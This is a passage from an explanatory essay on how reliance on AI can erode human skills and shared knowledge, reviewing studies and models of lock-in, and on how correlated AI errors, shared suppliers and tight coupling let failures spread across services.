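The paper's first version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that during practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On an exam without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but the students who had used it did no better on the exam than the textbook group, despite their much higher practice scores.

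Students seem to have used GPT Base to avoid practicing. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they copied its answers without understanding them, including wrong ones, and thought they had learned more than they had. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students can still copy their answers and may be more tempted to. The experiment covered only a few sessions in one subject, so it doesn't show whether the students caught up later.

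AI help does not always have this effect. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 participants, people given mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. Like GPT Tutor, this help supported the exercise instead of replacing it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effect between shorter and longer interventions, which is weak evidence against a harm that builds up over a course.

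Adults can also learn less at work when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin report a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most early in their careers. The programmers had to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before, and about half could ask an AI assistant for help. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing faults in code. Those with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

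Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored better than those who had it write everything. But the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn. The quiz also came right after a single session, while a working programmer would normally return to a library many times. The result on debugging is still worrying, because programmers who supervise AI-written code spend much of their time looking for faults.

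The evidence from young doctors is more encouraging. Seven of the Norwegian doctors had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began. AI raised the share of their examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres from 31.9% to 39.5%. After AI was removed, the share was 36.3%, which was no different from the start once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for the mix of patients. These doctors were, on average, about 17 months further into their careers in the second phase without AI than in the first. They might have been expected to improve in that time, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI held them back. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

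*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who trained with AI did better work later, though the finding comes from past records of only six doctors. The contrast with GPT Base may arise because the endoscopy software leaves more for the learner to do. A student given a finished answer to an equation has nothing left to work out, whereas a trainee who sees a box around a polyp learns what to look for while still steering the camera and deciding what to remove.

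These studies all concern people who had a place to learn, but Rohde worries that companies will stop offering one. Junior staff usually learn by doing simple work under supervision, and this is often the work that AI can take over first. A firm that hires fewer juniors may find ten years later that it has no seniors to replace those who retire. He calls the early part of this process masking, because good AI output makes it look as though the organisation still has the skill. Individuals can also be fooled. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up although it had slowed them by 19%. Tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of what they could do without them.

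### When a lost skill matters

People have let tools replace their skills before, usually with little regret. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects that writing will make people forgetful. The king had a point, since few people now memorise long poems, but hardly anyone would give up books to regain that ability. Calculators replaced much mental and written arithmetic, and even Park and colleagues, who are alarmed about AI, treat them as a safe case. If nobody misses those skills, it seems odd to worry about doctors losing the ability to spot polyps without AI.

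The philosopher Andy Clark gives this objection a theoretical basis. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. Otto looks up a museum's address there, while another person, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it counts as part of his mind. On this view, testing a doctor without her software is like testing Otto without his notebook, because both tests remove part of the person's mind. Clark made a similar case for AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that people have always built tools into their thinking.

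Even if the philosophy is wrong, people can gain far more from a tool than they lose if it is nearly always there and does the job better. One randomised trial in Sánchez's review found that AI raised adenoma detection by 14.4 percentage points, from 40.4% to 54.8%. If using AI also lowered doctors' detection rate without it by the full 6 points measured in the Polish study, the software would have to be unavailable about 70% of the time before patients were worse off on average. The gain is less certain than this calculation implies, though. At the Polish centres, the detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, no better than the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them performed below their usual standard when working without it.

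Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him and trusts what is written in it without a second thought. An AI service may fail either condition, since its supplier can withdraw it or suffer an outage, and it can make mistakes that its users ought to catch. Losing a skill therefore matters if people need that skill to check the tool or to work without it in an emergency.

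Memorising poems fails both parts of this test, because nobody needs to know the *Iliad* by heart to check a printed copy or to get through an emergency. Long division nearly fails both too. Calculators are almost never wrong, a broken one is cheap to replace, and a shopkeeper who can estimate will notice if she typed an extra zero. She still needs a rough sense of how large an answer should be, which schools can teach alongside calculators.

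Flying an airliner is a skill that people may need in an emergency. Bainbridge distinguished processes that operators can shut down safely from those they must keep stable. Flying is the second kind, because an aircraft can't stop in the air while someone relearns navigation.

Doctors who perform colonoscopies need to stay skilled at finding polyps mainly so that they can check the software. If the software stops working, a clinic can postpone routine examinations or continue them with somewhat lower detection, since most adenomas take years to become cancers. But when the software misses a polyp, it gives no alert, and the doctor will find the polyp only if she is still searching for herself. Programmers likewise need to stay skilled at debugging, or they have to take the AI's code on trust.

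Checking an AI tool does not always require everyone to keep the skill, because researchers can test the tool against known outcomes. In a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, also in Sánchez's review, researchers counted the cancers that came to light between screening rounds. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, so the higher detection with AI did not come with more missed cancers. No individual radiologist had to match the system for them to learn this. But such studies take years and cannot catch an error that appeared last month. To catch such an error, a hospital or agency needs at least some people who can judge individual cases.

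Keeping a few experts is much less useful in an emergency than for routine checks. A dozen good caseworkers could review a sample of a benefit office's automated decisions every week and probably spot a serious fault, but they could not take over the whole caseload if the office had to switch the software off.

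## Why dependence is hard to reverse

A benefit office that has lost its caseworkers could hire and train new ones. Whether it does depends partly on its switching cost, which is the money, time or output that people lose when they leave one product or method for another. Switching costs are a common cause of lock-in. For example, a factory that has bought machines and trained staff around one supplier may stay with that supplier after a better one appears.

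Adopting a chatbot may take almost no money or effort, but giving it up means rebuilding the skills that faded while people used it. The longer they use it, the more they have to rebuild, and the chatbot's price doesn't reflect this. Several mathematical models published in 2026 describe when people become trapped in this dependence. Nobody has tested the models on a population that adopted AI and then tried to give it up, so their numbers are not forecasts, but they help show what determines whether people can go back.

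### A model of skill and imitation

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which everyone does the same task and repeatedly chooses whether to use AI for it. Each person has a skill s, the quality of their work without AI, which ranges from 0 to 1 (an expert). People who work without AI get a benefit of s, and people who work with AI all get the same benefit, b. If b is 0.6, AI-assisted work is worth 60% as much as an expert's work without AI.

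Skill grows with practice and erodes with AI use:

without AI: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)

with AI: ds/dt = −λs

Here ds/dt is the speed at which skill changes, and λ is 0.2 per unit of time in the default settings. One unit is the average time before a person reconsiders how to work, which Lambiotte takes to be a week for illustration. If an expert starts using AI, their skill falls to 0.37 after five weeks and 0.05 after fifteen. Someone with no skill who starts practising reaches 0.63 after five weeks. Most professional skills probably change more slowly than this, but the model's thresholds depend only on how fast skills change compared with how often people reconsider.

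People change their way of working by imitation. About once a week, each person looks at one randomly chosen peer. If the peer works differently, the person copies them with probability

0.5 + 0.4 × (peer's earnings − own earnings)

When b is 0.6, an AI user who looks at an expert has a 66% chance of giving up AI. Copying the expert's choice doesn't give her the expert's skill, so if her own skill has eroded to 0.05, she now earns 0.05. After a week of practice her skill is still only 0.22, and if she then looks at an AI user, she has about a 65% chance of going back to AI.

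### Why the threshold for returning is so low

Suppose one person in a population of experts tries AI. She earns b from using it and everyone around her earns 1 from expert work, so others tend to adopt AI only if b is greater than 1.

If skills never eroded, people would give up AI as soon as b fell below 1. Because skills do erode, people keep it far longer. A holdout is someone who stops using AI when everyone else relies on it and nobody has any skill left. He earns almost nothing at first, improves with practice, and may go back to AI at any time. The population returns to unaided work only if each holdout wins over more than one other person before he gives up, just as an epidemic spreads only if each case infects more than one other. Lambiotte shows that this happens when a holdout's average skill over the time he holds out is greater than b.

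That average is low because holdouts soon go back to AI. If people copied their peers without regard to earnings, holdouts would go back at a rate of 0.5 per week, or after two weeks on average, and their average skill would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. In the model, people take some account of earnings, so the least skilled holdouts go back soonest and the average rises to 0.32. A dependent population therefore gives up AI only when b falls below about 0.32. Simulations that placed 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users agreed with this threshold. The holdouts' chance of winning over the majority fell to zero between b = 0.30 and b = 0.34.

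When b is between 0.32 and 1, either way of working can persist. If b is 0.5, for example, experts would ignore AI because it would halve the value of their work. But a population that already depended on AI would keep using it, even though its members could produce nearly twice as much after fifteen weeks' practice.

This result depends on the model's assumption that nobody plans ahead and no employer pays staff to practise. A manager who knew that fifteen weeks of poor work would raise her staff's skill from 0 to 0.95 might well pay for that practice. Lambiotte lists forward-looking decisions as a possible extension of the model. Planning helps less in essential services, though, because patients and benefit claimants cannot wait fifteen weeks while staff relearn their jobs.

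### Relearning, forgetting and who still has the skill

How quickly people forget a skill affects neither the threshold for adopting AI nor the threshold for returning. Experts have lost nothing when they first consider AI, so b must exceed 1 for them to adopt it, however fast their skills would fade. In a fully dependent population, a holdout starts from zero whether his skill took a month or ten years to disappear. The speed of relearning does affect the threshold for returning, because he has to relearn before he gives up. If people relearn twice as fast, that threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so they would abandon AI at values of b in that range, where they would otherwise have kept it.

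While some people still work without AI, the speed at which skills erode affects how easily the population becomes fully dependent. When b is 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust, the population tips into full dependence once more than 59% of its members use AI. If skills erode half as fast, the tipping point is 71%, and if they erode twice as fast, it is 48%.

The average level of skill can also be misleading. Suppose 70 of 100 workers use AI, 60 of the 100 are experts, and the rest have no skill. If the experts are all 30 of the non-users and 30 of the AI users, the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to his simulations implies that everyone ends up working without AI. If they are 6 of the non-users and 54 of the AI users, everyone ends up using it. The outcomes differ because people can see how well their peers work without AI only by looking at those who do so, and the AI users' expertise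 keeps fading. In simulations of this case, a forecast based on average skill was right 86% of the time. Adding the average skill of each group and the spread of skill among non-users raised that to 97%. An employer who tests all staff and finds that most can still do the job without AI may therefore be less safe than the result suggests.

### How a temporary advantage can last

A population of only experts has no AI users to imitate, so Lambiotte adds exploration, in which people choose a way of working at random 2% of the time. This represents curiosity, newcomers and occasional outages. People now always have a minority to copy, so the population switches more easily in both directions. Experts adopt AI once b passes 0.82, and a dependent population returns to expertise once b falls below 0.48.

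Suppose b is 0.6 and few people use AI. A supplier then cuts its price, which raises b to 1.2, and later restores the old price, which brings b back to 0.6. Lambiotte simulated this 20 times for each length of the offer. When the offer lasted 15 weeks, most people went back to unaided work in every run. At 16 weeks, adoption stayed high in 6 of the 20 runs, and at 17 weeks (about four months) or longer, it stayed high in all 20. In the runs where adoption stayed high, more than half of the people were still using AI 400 weeks (nearly eight years) later, although it was no better value than before the offer. Chance fluctuations would eventually return most people to unaided work, but they did not do so within the simulated period.

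The offer has to last this long because AI use must first spread from a small minority, and the new users' skills must then fade. People who stop using AI before their skills fade can work almost as well as before. The critical length is 37 weeks if skills erode at a quarter of the default speed, and 11 weeks if they erode at four times the default speed.

Dependence can also persist as AI-assisted work slowly loses value. In another simulation, b rose from 0.1 to 1.2 over about two years, stayed there for a while, and then fell at the same pace. Most people went back to unaided work only when b had dropped to 0.19, when AI-assisted work was worth less than a fifth of an expert's.

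Lock-in is less likely if expertise still helps people who use AI. Lambiotte tested this in a version of the model where AI-assisted work also loses some value as more people produce it. The range of b in which both ways of working could persist was 0.24 wide when the user's skill made no difference to AI-assisted work. It shrank to 0.14 when skill counted for a fifth as much with AI as without, and to 0.05 when it counted for two-fifths as much. Lock-in is therefore most likely where AI makes the user's knowledge irrelevant. For example, medical knowledge still helps a nurse who corrects an AI's draft decisions, but not one who only has time to click "approve".

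Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, and warns that its exact thresholds change under other rules of imitation. The main result seems more robust, because it assumes only that skills fade with disuse and that people judge a way of working by how well it serves others now.

### How shared knowledge can run down

Lambiotte assumes that practice always restores a skill, which is possible only if the knowledge behind the skill is still available to learn. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) examine what happens if that knowledge depends on people's effort. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. For example, a patient's symptoms are of little use to a doctor unless she understands how diseases work.

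When a doctor works through a difficult case, she finds an answer for her patient and also produces a little general knowledge that other doctors can use. She does the work for the answer, and her contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect how hard she works. AI that gives accurate advice on particular cases takes away much of her reason to make the effort. Her patient may be better off, but other doctors learn less from her.

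The stock needs constant additions because the world changes, for instance when new diseases appear. In simplified notation, the model's rule is

1/X′ = 1/(X + C) + V

X is the accuracy of shared knowledge now, X′ is its accuracy in the next period, C is what people add through their effort, and V is how much the world changes in between. Suppose V is 0.1, X is 5 and C is 5. Then X′ is also 5, so accuracy holds steady. If AI halves people's contributions to 2.5, X′ is about 4.3, and if they kept adding 2.5 each period, accuracy would settle near 3.9. But shared knowledge also makes it worthwhile to study a case, so as its accuracy falls, people make less effort and C falls further.

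Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly effort responds to reward. The elasticity of effort, ε, is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When the stock X is close to zero, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than the effort needed, so a small stock falls to zero. If ε is below 4, a small stock grows back, although more accurate AI still lowers the level it reaches.

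When ε is above 4 and AI accuracy is below a certain threshold, shared knowledge either stays high or collapses, depending on how much there was to begin with. If accuracy rises above the threshold, knowledge collapses completely from any starting point. A small improvement in AI accuracy can therefore cause a sudden drop in the level of knowledge a society can sustain.

Returning AI to its earlier accuracy might not undo the damage, because the stock of general knowledge may have fallen too low to recover. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that a regulator would then have to block all AI advice until people had rebuilt the stock, and afterwards limit how accurate the advice could be. This works only if enough knowledge remains for people to build on. Below that level, the stock would keep shrinking even without AI.

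### Are the conditions for collapse realistic?

An elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition, because a 10% fall in the reward for effort would then cut effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure the elasticity, as their work is purely theoretical, and they accept that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, can keep effort up. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that licensing, legal liability, reputation and the satisfaction of the work keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning, and that the elasticity varies widely between fields.

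Professional norms probably protect some kinds of effort better than others. A licensing body can make a doctor attend courses, but it cannot easily make her think hard about a case that software has already answered, which is the effort that produces new knowledge in the model. Her contributions to shared knowledge may also fall faster than her effort if she stops writing up unusual cases long before she stops treating them. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model. If contributions fall by 2% for every 1% fall in effort, a small stock of shared knowledge can shrink to nothing whenever the elasticity is above 2.

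In the blog post *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it is alike and works only for an immediate private benefit. Robbins draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues, who argue that women past childbearing age helped human groups survive by providing for the young. Senior experts play a similar part when they teach, set standards and correct errors. They don't do this work to get answers for themselves, so AI gives them little reason to stop. Shared knowledge never falls to zero if even a few people keep adding to it for reasons other than immediate private benefit.

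Another extension of Acemoglu and colleagues' model supports Robbins on this. In it, AI steadily adds to people's shared general knowledge directly, so that knowledge no longer falls to zero. It also partly answers Kallel and El Louadi's objection that the model leaves out AI's ability to make discoveries, such as the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. But shared knowledge can still settle at a low level, and more accurate AI advice still lowers it. The supply of senior experts may also shrink if firms train fewer juniors, as Rohde fears.

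There is some evidence that people have begun to share less. Kallel and El Louadi cite research on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. This fits the model, but it does not show that programmers know less, because they may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company documents.

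### The claimed threshold at 0.85

Park and colleagues make a more specific claim, that human skill collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of human capability. In their model, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate. If d is the share of tasks that they delegate, their skill changes according to

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − d) − βsd

Here α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting, and ε, unrelated to the elasticity above, is a small number that lets people with no skill begin to learn. The main difference from Lambiotte's model is the factor (s + ε), which means people with little skill learn very slowly. A population that has lost a skill therefore has trouble starting to relearn it.

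Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as AI capability was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 when capability was 0.85 and 0.16 when capability was 0.90. Without random variation, a population of experts loses its skills only when AI capability reaches 1, but chance fluctuations in the simulations make people lose them at lower capability. With other settings, the threshold ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92.

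The evidence behind these settings is thin. Park and colleagues say that they calibrated the model to education, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation. In each field, they chose the speed of forgetting that reproduces a single observed loss. For colonoscopy, they took the 21% relative fall in detection among the Polish doctors over 12 weeks and calculated

−ln(1 − 0.21)/12 ≈ 0.02 per week

A fall of 5% or 50% would have given a different speed and an equally perfect fit. The paper acknowledges that these fits have "zero degrees of freedom", which means that the data could not have contradicted the model. For education, the paper uses the exam scores of Turkish students who had practised with GPT-4. Those students scored lower than a comparison group on material they were still learning, which does not show how fast anyone forgets.

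Park and colleagues' main test uses more data, but the data are not about AI. They fitted the model to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of school students, between 2003 and 2022. The fit is close, but they used internet adoption to stand for delegation, and the data end in the year ChatGPT was released. At best, the result shows that scores tended to fall more where internet use was higher, which could have many causes, and it cannot show where a threshold in AI capability lies.

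The researchers also estimate AI capability by dividing models' scores on four professional and academic tests by those of human experts. On this measure, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. If the threshold were real and the measure sound, skills in the tested fields should have been heading for collapse since then. The losses measured so far are much smaller and open to dispute. However, the model's time steps have no fixed length, so the absence of a collapse by any particular date wouldn't refute it.

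The claim that dependence is practically irreversible also looks overstated. Park and colleagues write that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They say skill would take about 2,000 time units to climb from zero to one half, but elsewhere they give a recovery time of 78 units. Solving their equation with their values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 gives about 92 units. Even if people kept learning at their initial, slowest speed, they would need only 1,000 units, so the 2,000 figure does not fit the equation. Park and colleagues do describe the threshold as a hypothesis that needs testing.

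### What data would test these models

Testing Lambiotte's model requires repeated measurements of how much people use AI and how well they work without it. Studies of deskilling usually measure what people lose, but his result implies that the speed of relearning matters more for reversing dependence. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, researchers took the AI away and tested the doctors again, which is close to the right design. Further tests every few weeks would show how quickly any lost skill returned. Researchers could also follow organisations after a free trial or a long discount ends. If Lambiotte is right, short offers should have little lasting effect, but after longer ones people should keep using AI at a price they would once have refused.

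Testing Acemoglu and colleagues' model requires an estimate of how much effort falls as AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times. Researchers would count contributions to shared knowledge, such as documentation and published solutions, and would distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop. They would also need access to private channels, or they could mistake a move to those channels for a decline. Even then, they would learn only how visible contributions respond over a few years, while a collapse depends on how effort responds over decades. The possibility of collapse would be much less worrying if people used the time that AI saves them to work on harder problems and shared what they found.

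Observing how people relearn a lost skill would help to decide between Lambiotte's model and Park and colleagues'. In Lambiotte's equation, people who start from zero improve fastest at the beginning and regain 18% of full skill in the first week. In Park and colleagues' equation, they improve very slowly at first, and more than half of the 92 units pass before skill reaches 0.1. A benefit office retraining its caseworkers would see progress almost at once if Lambiotte were right, but if Park and colleagues were right, it would see so little progress for so long that it might abandon the retraining just before it began to work.

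## How one failure reaches many services at once

Slow recovery is much more dangerous when many services fail together. A benefit office that loses its software can perhaps borrow caseworkers from a neighbouring region while its own staff relearn the job, but no region has caseworkers to spare if they all lose the same software on the same day. Services can fail together because they share something that breaks (a common-cause failure) or because they depend on each other (a cascade).

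### Why a second supplier helps less than it seems

Suppose a hospital can use AI systems from three suppliers, each of which is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are down together one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about 32 seconds a year. But if a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from something all three share, such as a data centre, that shared cause alone stops all three for 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year.

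Engineers who assess nuclear plants use a formula of this kind, known as the beta-factor model. If each of n systems is down for a share q of the time, and a share β of that downtime has a common cause, then

time with all n down ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The number of suppliers affects only the second term, which is tiny with three. Adding a fourth supplier would cut the hospital's downtime by about 23 seconds a year, while halving β would cut it by more than four hours. Three suppliers are still far better than one, which would be down for 88 hours a year. But a hospital that planned for 32 seconds of downtime a year would be badly unprepared for nine hours.

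The hospital usually can't estimate β well because suppliers rarely disclose everything their services rely on. An Anadolu Agency report in Daily Sabah warns that backups and alternative suppliers may have the same underlying weakness.

Even after an incident, it can be hard to tell a shared cause from coincidence. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, three chatbots from rival companies, all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but rarely hit all three at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" affected. No public information confirms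 a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open both coincidence and a shared dependency that outsiders cannot see.

The question is hard to settle partly because the odds of a coincidence depend on which faults are counted. By a rough calculation, if each chatbot were down 1% of the time, in independent outages of about an hour, all three would be down at once about once in 40 years. If smaller faults are included, so that each chatbot is impaired 3% of the time, all three would be impaired at once about every year and a half. Users may also have moved from one failing chatbot to another and overloaded it, which would make the incident partly a cascade.

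Cursor, a coding tool, uses models from more than one company, but it still had problems on the day of the ChatGPT outage. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Cursor attributed these problems to the failures of Grok and Claude.

### When different models make the same mistake

AI models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes even if their outages never coincide. If a hospital uses one language model to check another, the check is useful only if the two tend to make different mistakes.

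*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. In a larger collection, with 349 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

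Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did accurate models, even if they came from different companies. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains why a better baseline is hard to find. When most models miss a question, either the question is difficult or the models share a flaw, and researchers can tell which only if they also test models of a different kind. In one of the paper's comparisons, OpenAI's models did not seem correlated with each other until the researchers added more diverse models. A low measured correlation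 among similar models is therefore weak evidence that they are independent.

When several models give the same wrong answer, it hardly matters to someone relying on them whether the question or the models are to blame. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. But a majority vote among the 15 was right only 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Some of that gap comes from including weaker models in the vote. But if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. A tenant who gets the same eviction deadline from three chatbots is therefore probably more reassured than she should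 be.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent opinions. If N forecasters are equally good and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between copies of the same model was about 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%. Using different models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different models. It estimates that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, though the formula above gives 1.2. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers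 can overstate how diverse a set of models is, and that auditors should measure how the models behave.

Using one model to check another can fail when both make the same mistakes. Suppose a benefit office's software decides 100,000 cases and gets 5,000 of them wrong. A second model that also errs 5% of the time, but independently, would miss about 250 of those errors. If it repeats half of the first model's mistakes, it will miss 2,500. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they had models mark each other's answers. The marking model overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In the dependence test, shared errors lengthen D, the time until someone notices a failure. They may also leave the office more confident in its decisions, because a second system approved them.

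*The Oracle's Fingerprint* describes the monoculture in forecasting as built but not yet activated. Human forecasters on the platform Metaculus were still much more accurate than the best model in its comparison, with an average error score of 0.084 against the model's 0.161 (lower is better). These forecasters can expose mistakes that the models share, but they would lose much of that ability if they began to take their forecasts from the models.

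### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can lose everything to one disease. Algorithmic monoculture, named by analogy, means that many organisations use the same algorithm to make decisions. The obvious danger is that they all fail together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse in normal conditions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

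In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm. The two recruiters make independent errors, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the error models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each firm does better on average with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. The average value of the first firm's hire then rises from 7.14 to 7.36, but the average for the firm that chooses second falls from 5.27 to 5.00. Their combined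 total falls slightly, from 12.41 to 12.36. The second firm does worse because it takes the next name on the same list the first firm used, including any errors. Its own recruiter would have assessed the remaining candidates independently and might have spotted a good one that the first firm had missed.

The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and a somewhat better algorithm would eliminate it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The paradox is real, but it is a poor reason to expect large total losses.

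Totals can hide what happens to individuals, though. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none, although the firms held just as many interviews. Applicants who are poorly suited to the job should rank low everywhere, but so will applicants whom the models misjudge in the same way, and they will have no other firm to try.

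A mistake of this kind is more serious in essential services than in hiring. If three insurers use models that make the same mistake about a rare disease, a patient with that disease gains nothing by switching between them. Each insurer may notice nothing unusual, because it refuses only a few such patients a year.

### How tight coupling lets failures spread

Services that share no supplier and no algorithm can still fail together if they need each other. In his influential book *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described how small faults grow. He called a system tightly coupled if its parts affect each other quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that people have little chance to pause it or substitute something else. A pharmacy that receives each day's medicines that morning is tightly coupled to its wholesaler, while one with a month's stock is loosely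 coupled. In the dependence test, the pharmacy with daily deliveries has a very short H, the time from a failure to serious harm.

Perrow thought tight coupling was most dangerous in complex systems, whose parts interact in ways nobody planned. Operators of such a system can't work out what is happening before the fault spreads. He therefore called accidents in these systems normal, meaning rare but unavoidable. He also argued that adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

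Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. But those organisations rely on experienced staff who rehearse for trouble and have the authority to act on what they see. If AI takes over the routine work, the staff may lose that experience. AI may also tighten the coupling, for example by improving a shop's forecasts. The shop can then hold less stock, which saves money and reduces waste on ordinary days but leaves less food on the shelves when deliveries stop.

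*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; revised version published in *Nature*, 2010) quantifies how coupling two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them, can spread failures. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station's electricity. A station or computer also works only while it is linked to the main cluster of its own network, the large group of members that can still reach each other.

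If failures strike at random and members have k links on average, the share of members that must survive the initial failure for a main cluster to remain is

one network alone: 1/k

two coupled networks: 2.4554/k

If each member has four links, a single network holds together until about 75% of its members are gone, but a pair of coupled networks collapses once about 39% are gone.

The equations also show how the damage builds up. Suppose 40% of the power stations fail, along with the computers that depend on them. Some of the remaining stations lose their link to the main grid, so only 53% of all stations still work. The computers that depend on the newly isolated stations then fail, which cuts other computers off from the main communication network and leaves 43% of the computers working. The stations that needed the lost computers fail in turn, leaving 39% of the stations, and the losses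 continue back and forth until both networks have fallen apart. If the grid did not need the computers, the losses would have stopped with 53% of the stations still working.

The pair gives little warning that it is close to collapse. If 35% of the stations fail at the start, the cascade stops with 46% still working. Just before the threshold, about 31% survive, and just beyond it almost none do. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, members with very many links, help a single network survive random failures but lose this advantage in a coupled pair, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail with it.

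These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that links are random, every member needs exactly one partner to function, nobody repairs anything, and there are no batteries or manual controls. The model also leaves out overload, which can make a real power line fail even if it is well connected. The result shows that two networks can each pass a stress test on their own and still collapse together after a much smaller loss, but the 39% figure is not a forecast for any real grid.

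*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up to the paper of the same title, also covers networks that are only partly coupled. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed the same year that if few enough members depend on the other network, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline. A control room with its own generator, or a station that staff can run by hand, removes one such dependency, so a fallback can protect other sites as well as the one that pays for it.

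### The outages of 2025 and 2026

Real outages show both routes at work, but AI played a smaller part in them than much of the public discussion suggested.

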